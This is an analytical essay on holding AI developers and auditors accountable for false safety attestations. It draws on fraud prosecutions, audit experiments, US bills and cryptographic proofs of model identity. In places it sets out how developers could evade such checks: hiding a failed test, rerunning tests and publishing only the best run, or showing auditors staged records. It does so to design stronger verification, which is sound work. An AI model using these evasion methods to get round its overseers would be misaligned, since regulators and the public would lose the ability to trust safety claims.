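Criminologists have much evidence on whether likelier or harsher punishment deters more, but most of it concerns theft and violence. Nagin (2013) reviewed this evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime, while lengthening already long sentences does little. On this evidence, raising the maximum sentence from 10 years to 20, as section 906 does for wilful certification, should deter less than detecting more false certificates.

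Tax returns give more direct evidence, since each one is a signed statement of fact. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority sent some of them a letter saying it would certainly audit their next return, told others by letter that the chance was one in two, and sent the rest no letter. The letters led people to declare more of the income that only they could report, and the warning of a certain audit had the larger effect. Almost nobody hid income that an employer or bank had already reported to the authority. The legal penalties were the same for everyone, so the differences came from the chance of discovery.

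There is less research on companies. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a 2014 Campbell Collaboration review by Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, pooled the available studies and found little consistent evidence that new laws or punishments deter corporate crime on their own. Combining measures such as inspections, penalties and advice had clearer effects. The studies covered very different offences, from pollution to unsafe workplaces, and few were experiments. The review therefore does not show that personal penalties are useless, but a legislature that added them to an AI law without funding inspections would be relying on the measure with the weakest evidence.

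### Technology executives

Three American cases show how prosecutors and regulators have treated individuals over statements about technology.

In November 2016, Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, learned that hackers had stolen millions of user records. Ten days earlier, he had testified about the company's security to the Federal Trade Commission, which was still investigating a previous breach. Sullivan told his team that the news "can't get out". Security Boulevard's *Former Uber CISO's Conviction Affirmed by Trial Court* (2023) describes the agreement he negotiated. Uber would pay the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding security researchers, and they would sign a document saying that they "Did not take or store any data", which they knew was false.

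In October 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony, according to the Justice Department's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Neither offence is false certification. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, SecurityWeek's *Former Uber CSO Joe Sullivan Avoids Prison Time Over Data Breach Cover-Up* reports. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026), so the convictions stand.

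Sullivan's conviction depended on what he did after he learned the truth, and his own messages helped prove it. An AI officer would face a similar risk for hiding a failed test from an investigator, but not for signing a careless report and never revisiting it.

The SolarWinds case turned out differently. Hackers broke into the software company's products in 2020 and used them to reach many of its customers. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. It alleged "materially false and misleading statements" about the company's cybersecurity, according to NYU Law. In July 2024 a judge threw out most of the claims but let a narrow set of fraud claims proceed against Brown (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025). These claims concerned a statement about security practices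 on the company's website, and nobody had been required to certify that statement.

In July 2025 the two sides told the court they had agreed to settle, but on 20 November the SEC dropped the case for good. The agency wrote in *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) that it did so "in the exercise of its discretion". Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds* notes that the agency had a new enforcement director, who signed the filing, and that the defendants gave up any claim for their legal fees. No court decided whether the statement was false or whether Brown knew it. A signatory's chance of punishment therefore depends partly on who runs the agency several years after she signs.

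According to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*, security executives also objected to the case because they feared that the SEC would use honest internal reports of weaknesses against the people who wrote them, and that security chiefs would then stop putting weaknesses in writing. The concern is reasonable, because a safety team should record a model's failures bluntly. An AI law could protect such records unless they show that the officer signed a statement that contradicted what she had read.

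In April 2025 prosecutors charged Albert Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud over claims about the AI in Nate, an app he founded that was supposed to complete online purchases automatically. Each charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. The Justice Department's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that he told investors the app worked without human help except in unusual cases, and raised more than $40 million partly on that basis. It also alleges that the automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. The allegations are unproven, and Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025. He is allowed to live in Spain while on bail, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025).

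The alleged lie was unusually easy to check with access to the company's internal data, because Nate had a dashboard that displayed the automation rate. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and called the rate a trade secret. An investor who had insisted on seeing it could have learned the actual rate in an afternoon.

Founders who lie to investors about money can receive long prison sentences. Joseph Sanberg, a co-founder of the financial start-up Aspiration, used documents showing $250 million in available cash when the company had less than $1 million, according to the Justice Department (2026). He pleaded guilty and received 14 years. American Banker's *Aspiration Bank co-founder sentenced to 14 years for fraud* compares this with seven years for Charlie Javice, who defrauded a bank that bought her start-up.

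Who the victim is also seems to matter. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, went on trial over claims that its tests were accurate. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients, who had never dealt with her directly. Members of the public who rely on an AI safety report are more like the patients than the investors.

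### AI developers and the stock market

As of December 2026, no court or regulator is publicly known to have fined, banned or imprisoned an executive of a frontier AI developer for a false statement about a model's safety. Nearly all the individuals facing prison over statements about advanced AI are in the chip cases. Executives of frontier developers may not have been penalized because they have told the truth, or because the laws are new, penalize the company rather than the individual, and cover claims that outsiders can rarely check.

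A stock-market listing would add personal liability without any new AI law. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are already listed, so their chief executives sign Sarbanes-Oxley certificates every quarter. To sell shares to the public, a private developer would first have to file a registration statement signed by its chief executive, its finance chief and most of its directors. Investors can sue the signatories over a material falsehood in the statement without proving that they knew it was false. A signatory has a defence if she investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, which amounts to the duty of inquiry that SB 1047 would have created. Once listed, the developer would also have to file the quarterly certificates.

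These signatures would cover some safety claims. If the company wrote in its annual report that "we test every model for dangerous biological capabilities before release", but had skipped one, the two officers would have certified a false statement. They would also have to certify that important information reaches them, so the chief executive could face personal consequences if a safety team's warnings never did. The certificate would not cover a system card on the developer's website, but a false claim there could still lead to a fraud case if it misled investors, as the surviving SolarWinds claims suggest.

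The main limitation is that materiality under securities law depends on what matters to a reasonable investor. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion hides a 1% chance that its model will contribute to an accident that kills 60 people, and the accident would cost the company $2 billion. The expected loss to shareholders is $20 million, or 0.004% of the company's value. A court might well consider that immaterial, even though the risk would probably matter to the people who could be killed.

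## Audits in place of self-attestation

An audit avoids the hardest part of a case against an individual, which is proving what she knew. An auditor only has to find out whether a signed statement is true. Two American programmes first relied on suppliers' own signatures. The Pentagon later added outside inspections to one, and the White House stopped requiring the other.

### Cybersecurity at defence contractors

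Since the end of 2017, defence contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information have had to meet 110 security requirements. At first the Pentagon mostly accepted a contractor's signature on the contract as assurance that it met them. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the contractors it examined did not consistently meet the requirements. Some allowed weak passwords, did not require a second proof of identity at login, or left known security flaws unfixed.

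From late 2020, contractors also had to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and file the result. According to the Justice Department, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told the company in July 2022 that its true score was −142, but it did not correct the filing until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act case.

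Other organisations have settled similar cases. Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022, Penn State University $1.25 million in 2024, Raytheon and a successor business $8.4 million in 2025, and Georgia Tech's research arm $875,000 the same year. Insiders started all five cases, and the organisations, not the people who had signed, paid the settlements.

The Pentagon's remedy is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC. Contractors with the least sensitive information still assess themselves. Most of those that must meet the 110 requirements will need a certificate from an outside assessor every three years, and government inspectors will assess the few with the most sensitive work. The contractor chooses and pays the outside assessor, but a separate body accredits assessment firms, and a firm may not assess a company it has recently advised. A senior official at the contractor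 must also affirm every year that it still complies, so the Pentagon still relies on signed statements between assessments.

The Pentagon estimated that an outside assessment and the yearly affirmations would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, and a larger one about $118,000. It expected about 77,000 companies to need an outside assessment. The first phase, which began on 10 November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessments. Under the rule's timetable, the second phase began on 10 November 2026 and makes the outside certificate a condition of many new contracts. Fewer than 100 firms were authorized to carry out assessments when the first phase began. At that number, each would have to assess more than 250 companies a year.

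### The form for software suppliers

From 2024, companies that sold software to federal agencies had to sign a form attesting to four sets of development practices, such as protecting their programmers' computers and scanning code for known flaws. The chief executive or an employee with authority to bind the company signed the form, which carried a warning that a wilful lie could violate section 1001. A supplier could instead submit an assessment by an approved outsider, but agencies had no routine way to check the forms.

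President Biden ordered such checks in his last week in office. The federal cybersecurity agency was to compare a sample of the forms with evidence from the suppliers, and officials could refer failures to the attorney general. President Trump cancelled this part of the order in June 2025. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement for the forms. The office called the process unproven and burdensome, and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said that a single form for everyone discouraged agencies from setting requirements to suit their own risks, and that the policy did not address insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form.

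The budget office was right that nobody had proved the form's value. But without checking a random sample of signed forms, the office couldn't know how many were false or whether the form was worth its cost.

### The Gujarat experiment

An outside audit can be as unreliable as a signature if the auditor wants to please the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that tested this with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state already required many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their smoke and waste water and report the readings. Each factory chose its auditor, agreed the fee and could hire someone else the next year.

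The researchers divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, about one in five, soon after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

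Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were not genuine.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was too high. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one but kept passing dirty factories under the old one, so recruiting more honest auditors can't explain the improvement.

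Factories in the second group also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones made most of the cuts, probably because an honest report could expose them to the harshest penalties, such as closure, which the regulator reserved for extreme violations.

Because the researchers made all the changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. But a later experiment by the same four researchers suggests that more visits alone would not have been enough. They roughly doubled inspections at some Gujarat factories, and although inspectors found more violations, pollution hardly fell. The regulator was already sending inspectors to the factories it suspected most, so the extra visits rarely uncovered violations bad enough to punish.

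### What would keep an AI auditor honest

Suppose an auditor charges an AI developer $5 million a year and expects to keep the contract for another ten years if the developer is happy. A critical report could cost the auditor $50 million in future fees. A law can forbid the developer to tie payment to the audit's result, but the developer can still pay this year's fee in full and hire another auditor next year. If a regulator assigned the auditor and paid it from a levy on developers, the developer could not respond to a critical report by replacing the auditor.

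Repeat checks also work better if auditors can't predict them. A second team could redo a random fifth of an auditor's work, for example by rereading a test log or running a test again. An auditor who falsified ten items would then have an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^10).

The method suits narrow factual claims, such as the officer's statement that she had run twelve tests. It works less well for judgements, because a disagreement between two teams would be weak evidence that either had lied.

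Random assignment also works less well with few auditors. If only three organisations can examine a frontier developer, each will audit the same clients again every few years, and its staff may hope to work for them. Making staff wait a year or two before moving between an auditor and a developer would help. But even with three auditors, a developer that couldn't choose among them would have less power over them than the Gujarat factories had over the auditors they hired.

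### Assurance levels for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI audits. Private auditors with access to confidential information would check a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, not only its released models, because a model can do harm inside the company or be stolen before release. Some of the plan's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business from the plan.

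Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. A developer that grants more access can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and whether the results are published. Readers therefore need to know how much an auditor could see, so the plan sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels".

At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

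The levels are useful because an auditor's honest opinion can be based on staged evidence. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that auditors counted replicas as servers. An AI developer could similarly show its auditor genuine records of twelve tests and hide a thirteenth that went badly. A level 1 auditor could truthfully report that the twelve records were in order. A reader who saw the level on the first page would know that the auditor had not ruled out hidden tests.

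Under the plan, each audit would also state the assumptions it depended on, and the opinion would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true. For example, if an auditor approved a model on the assumption that customers could reach it only through the developer's servers, the opinion would lapse on the day the developer published the weights. A financial auditor's signature, by contrast, stays on the annual report even if circumstances later change.

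Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for standard contracts that would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the federal board that has overseen the auditors of listed companies since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so a bad enough opinion would put the auditor out of business, though the individual who signed it would not necessarily pay anything.

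### State bills on AI audits

Early drafts of California's SB 53 required an annual outside audit of large developers from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois has gone further. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the state's legislature passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill that includes independent audits, shortly before two members of Congress published a federal draft that includes independent verifiers. SB 315 has developers hire their own auditors, which was also the weakness of the old system in Gujarat.

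Federal law could limit such state audits because the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, bans new state duties, including third-party audits. Representative Lori Trahan's November outline would leave stricter state rules in place, but she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a developer that obtained it would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its model. That defence would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to choose a lenient certifier. Strict certifiers might have lost customers and gone out of business.

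AB 1405 would require people who carry out AI audits under state law to enrol with a state agency. It would also restrict auditors' conflicts of interest and let the public report their misconduct, but it would not force any developer to undergo an audit. A public register would help developers and regulators avoid auditors with bad records, but an auditor's failings will only be recorded if somebody checks their work.

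### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord creates no legal duties. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, have an internal team check them, and work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Under the accord, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

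The accord does not define "independent". According to an analysis in the National Law Review, it also sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results. A company could pick a friendly evaluator, give it little access, and announce that it had passed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Those standards may close some of these gaps, but the companies being audited would be the ones writing them.

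The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more positive. It sees an advantage in letting developers choose auditors who don't need a government licence, because licensing can slow an industry down. It also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that broke these commitments after making them publicly. The commission could treat it as deceptive to announce an independent audit that never took place, but a company that hired a weak auditor and described the audit accurately would have a good defence.

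Board members may also know too little to challenge a clean report, and the accord sets no penalty for ignoring a critical one. In Gujarat the regulator received the auditor's readings and could close the factory, whereas under the accord the reports go to directors of the audited company.

### Auditors and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside examination. Every large developer would need a third party to check each year whether it had followed its own safety framework. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also have to retain an "independent verification organization". This organization would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models the developer uses only internally.

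| | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor may see | Who signs | Who answers for a false opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody under the accord |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | The developer | All records, staff and systems reasonably needed | The lead auditor | The section's fines name only developers |
| FRONTIER Act, verifier | The developer, from a list of licensed organisations | The same, without redactions | The lead partner | The organisation can lose its licence; its liability for damages is very limited |

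The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the bill forbids the developer and its yearly auditor to have a financial interest in each other or to make any payment depend on the audit's result. It does not stop the developer from replacing an auditor that reports too many problems. Applicants for a verifier's licence would have to demonstrate their independence from the AI industry, although verifiers would earn fees from its largest companies. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how independent the verifiers were.

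Other parts of the bill protect the verifier's findings better. The verifier would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't get it softened before officials saw it. Within 14 days, the developer would have to explain in writing what it was doing about the recommendations, and the verifier would then sign an opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the developer to stop using the model. Defying such an order could cost the developer $10 million a day and, if wilful, would be a crime, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

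The Commerce Department could also demand a fresh assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This is close to the repeat checks in Gujarat, but the department would decide when to use it, and a verifier's work might go years without being rechecked. A legal requirement to repeat a random share of assessments, such as one in five, would fix this cheaply.

The bill's rules on audits may still change. Trahan's new version would add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January 2027, is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

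### The verifier's certificate and its immunity

The lead partner of a verification organisation would sign a stricter statement than anyone at the developer. She would certify that the report "is accurate and does not omit any material information", that her organisation was qualified and had no conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the rules. The certificate has no qualifier such as "to the best of my knowledge".

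The bill forbids a verifier from knowingly making a material misrepresentation, but the fines in the same section apply only to developers. The verifier would also be immune from almost all claims for losses caused by a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term the bill borrows from the law protecting makers of vaccines and other emergency medicines. Under that definition, a person must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known there was no legal or factual justification, and ignored an obvious risk, so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victims must prove all of this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than is usual in civil cases.

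Suppose the partner certifies that her team read the logs of all twelve tests, although she knows it read only four. One of the eight unread logs shows that the model gives dangerous help. The developer releases the model, and an attacker uses it to kill 60 people and destroy $2 billion of property. The property owners could not sue the verifier. The victims' families could, but they might well lose if she had skipped the logs to save money and had not expected anyone to get hurt. They could not use the court's powers to demand her emails until the verifier had had a chance to ask for a dismissal.

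She could still go to prison if she lied knowingly and wilfully. Her report goes to a federal department, so such a lie would probably violate section 1001, and the immunity covers claims for loss, not prosecutions. But if she had carelessly assumed that her team had read everything, she would face no personal penalty under these provisions. When someone does lie, the bill would largely remove the civil case, which requires less proof, and leave the kind of criminal case that prosecutors find hard to win.

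There are good reasons for some immunity. A verifier with $20 million in annual fees could never pay for a $2 billion disaster, and few insurers would cover it. Without protection, careful organisations might refuse the work and leave it to those with nothing to lose. The developer also remains liable, because the immunity protects only the verifier. Some of the verifier's conclusions are also judgements on which honest people will differ. For example, the bill calls risk mitigation acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which a verifier cannot determine from logs.

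These reasons support protecting a verifier's judgements much more than they support protecting its factual statements about the audit. Congress could keep the immunity for a verifier's view that a risk was acceptable, but make the verifier liable for careless statements about what it examined, up to a cap of perhaps ten times its fee. A verifier paid $5 million could then owe at most $50 million, a risk an insurer could price. Liability on that scale would probably lead the partner signing the statement to ask to see her team's notes first.

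The threat of losing its licence would also make a verifier careful. The Commerce Department would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had assessed turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and proposed an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. The department wouldn't need to prove that anyone lied. But a verifier, like an overcautious officer, could protect itself by reporting every conceivable weakness. The department may also hesitate to close one of only three verifiers, because the developers that depended on it would have no other verifier to use.

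### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. A company that barely qualifies as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so two $5 million reports a year would add 0.3%. For a company that barely qualifies as large and spends about $333 million a year, one $5 million audit a year would add 1.5%. That is a heavier burden, but a simpler check of whether the company followed its framework should cost less. The CMMC figures are a reason not to extend the same duty to tens of thousands of small companies.

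Secrecy is a more serious problem, because every outsider who sees a model's weights or a dangerous test result could leak them. For the yearly audit, the FRONTIER Act would let a developer keep the material on its own premises and restrict note-taking and copying. But those restrictions can make an audit worse, since an auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend her findings later. The developer could store the notes in a sealed file that only the auditor and the government can open. A verifier's report would have to state any important limit on access, which would at least warn readers that a clean opinion was based on incomplete access.

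There may also be too few people who can do the work. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no healthy market of independent verifiers exists today. It therefore proposes that government staff examine every covered developer at first. Once there were enough accredited verifiers, each developer would choose one for each type of risk while the government continued its own examinations. In the final phase, the government would assign a second verifier instead of examining every developer itself, though it would always carry out some examinations.

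This plan comes closest to the Gujarat system. If the developer's chosen verifier found nothing and the assigned one found a serious fault, officials would know where to investigate. However, the government would have to recruit experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Covering only a few developers makes recruitment easier. Teams of 20 for each of five companies would require 100 specialists, a difficult but not absurd target.

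The best reason not to expect too much from early audits is that there is no agreed test yet for whether a model is safe enough, so an auditor's approval could give people more confidence than the evidence justifies. ARI separates two jobs that often go under the same name: checking whether a developer did what its framework required, which a private verifier could do, and deciding whether the framework is good enough, which ARI would always leave to the government.

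Auditors can start checking now whether a developer skipped a test, changed a threshold after seeing the result or released a different file from the one it tested. They don't need a complete science of AI safety to do this. They should sign their findings separately from any opinion on whether the model is safe.

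## Technical proofs and whistleblowers

Outsiders can sometimes discover a false attestation without a full audit. If a developer supplies a cryptographic proof, anyone with a computer can check certain claims about its model. An employee who saw what happened may know that a claim is false. In the inspection game, either proofs or employee reports would lower the share of false claims by making checks cheaper.

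### Hashes

The digital fingerprint that settles claim 1 (this is the tested file) comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one number in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same one. The invented developer could use hashes to tie its whole test report to one model:

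1. Before testing, it hashes the weights, the safety filters, the test program and the questions.
2. It runs the tests and writes the four hashes into the report next to the results.
3. The officer signs the report.
4. The developer hashes the signed report and files that hash with the regulator the same day.

A recipient can then confirm claim 1 and check whether the filters are the ones the developer tested. If the developer later replaces a bad score, the report will no longer match the regulator's hash. But a developer can hash an invented score as easily as a real one, so claims 3 and 4 (the tests ran and gave these results) still depend on the developer's honesty.

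Harmless changes also break the hash match. If the data centre compresses the weights to fit on fewer chips, the model may behave almost as before, but its hash will be entirely different. Customers who use the model through the developer's servers can't compute a hash because they never receive the weights.

### Tests inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can sign a statement about which program is running inside, using a secret key that the manufacturer controls. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use enclaves to let a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other run a test together:

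1. The enclave starts a publicly known program and creates an encryption key. The processor signs a record of both.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends in its encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. It signs a statement linking the score to the hashes of the weights, the program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.
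5. When customers later use the model through another enclave, that enclave compares the model's hash with the log and refuses to run a different one.

The developer doesn't see the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor doesn't see the weights. If the hardware is sound, the signed statement settles claims 1, 3 and 4 for tests run this way.

The prototype ran Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions from each of three standard tests. It produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual type of AI chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times instead matches a run on an ordinary processor without an enclave. The researchers also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with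 58.9% uncompressed.

Most of this penalty came from using ordinary processors, and newer GPUs have their own secure mode. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that this mode reduced the output of Nvidia's H100 by 4% to 8%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software settings. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field.

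A developer that owns the machine has plenty of time to attack it. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and forge their signatures. Tests should therefore run in a data centre that the developer doesn't control. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which signature to trust. But the weights or questions could leak from any of the extra enclaves.

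### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For a language model, it can show that one particular set of weights produced a reply while keeping the weights secret:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It answers a request with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Ordinary AI arithmetic involves rounding, and the result can change with the order of the calculations.
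3. It expresses the calculation as a huge set of equations and computes a proof that they all hold for the committed weights.
4. Anyone with the commitment, the request and the reply can check the proof. The check tests the equations at random points, where a wrong calculation would almost certainly fail.

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype of such a system. It tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that one H100 could process about 110 tokens a second, and that a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Proving took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. These are Anthropic's own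 measurements, but they show fast progress. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model.

FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens at a time or replies that involve random choices between words, as most chatbot replies do. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, adds that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request. The researchers compared 192 replies from the ordinary version of the model with the whole-number version, and none matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the proof would cover a slightly different model from the one they used.

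*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves the whole reply, including any random choices. It proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. But the whole-number version of the model was noticeably less accurate at predicting text. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so Solberg recommends the system for auditors of open models.

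At that price, proving 200 attempts at each of the officer's twelve tests would cost about $154. A frontier model is much larger, but even at 100 times the price, the proofs would cost about $15,000, far less than an audit. But proving every reply to every customer would multiply the developer's computing bill by about 50.

Some researchers reduce computing time by proving only part of a calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters into 163 chunks and proves five of them, three chosen at random and two fixed in advance. The proofs took 1,259 seconds for a context of only eight tokens. A provider that used a different model would probably fail on any chunk, but if it altered a single chunk, the random selection would have only about a 2% chance of including it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes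 further and reveals only selected paths through the network. Its check takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for a full proof of a 7-billion-parameter model, but it covers much less of the calculation.

| Method | Model tested | Measured cost | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Any | Minutes of computing | Claim 1 |
| Enclave on an ordinary processor (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the GPU price | Claims 1, 3 and 4, if the hardware is sound |
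| FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active | 72–94 times the GPU time | Which model gave a reply |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters | 41–50 times the computing time | Which model gave a reply, for the whole reply |

FlashProve and Sable support claim 4 only if the checker can also see the questions and scoring rules. For a weapons test, the checker would probably be a regulator, not the public. None of these methods settles claim 2, because a file of weights doesn't record how much computation went into training it. Nor do they settle claim 6, which concerns what the recipient will do.

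### What a valid proof leaves open

Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence, even when accurate, doesn't support the claim. A cryptographic proof can fix only the first problem. If the officer proves that her model gave no dangerous answers to 20 questions, she has proved claim 4, but those answers are still weak evidence for claim 5, that the model cannot give serious help with a biological weapon.

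A developer can also repeat a test until it gets a good result. If the developer ran the 20-attempt test three times and published only the best run, the dangerous model's chance of passing would rise from 67% to 96% (1 − 0.33^3), and the published proof would still be valid. The enclave should therefore record the start of every test in the public log, so that a missing result is visible.

Proofs would still help a regulator, because its experts could spend their time judging whether the test was hard enough instead of checking whether it took place. Anthropic also suggests using proofs to check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

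### Checking where chips are

A chip can provide some evidence of its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a built-in key and sends back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly twice that distance from Singapore. A slow answer proves little, because a busy network can also cause a delay.

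This check would probably have exposed replicas like those in the Super Micro case, because they couldn't have signed anything. But it shows only where a chip is, not who rents it or what they run on it, so it supports only part of an end-use statement. A Malaysian data centre, for example, could pass every check while serving a Chinese weapons laboratory.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would also have to report credible signs of diversion. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill lapses in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Nvidia has developed location software that customers can choose to install, but a smuggler would leave it off. A compulsory system could reduce Nvidia's sales. In July 2025 China's internet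 regulator summoned the company over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had such functions.

### What insiders add

An employee can expose lies that no cryptographic proof would catch. An engineer who watched the twelfth test crash knows that claim 3 is false, and her emails may show that the officer knew it too. She can therefore make it more likely that the lie is discovered and that prosecutors prove guilt.

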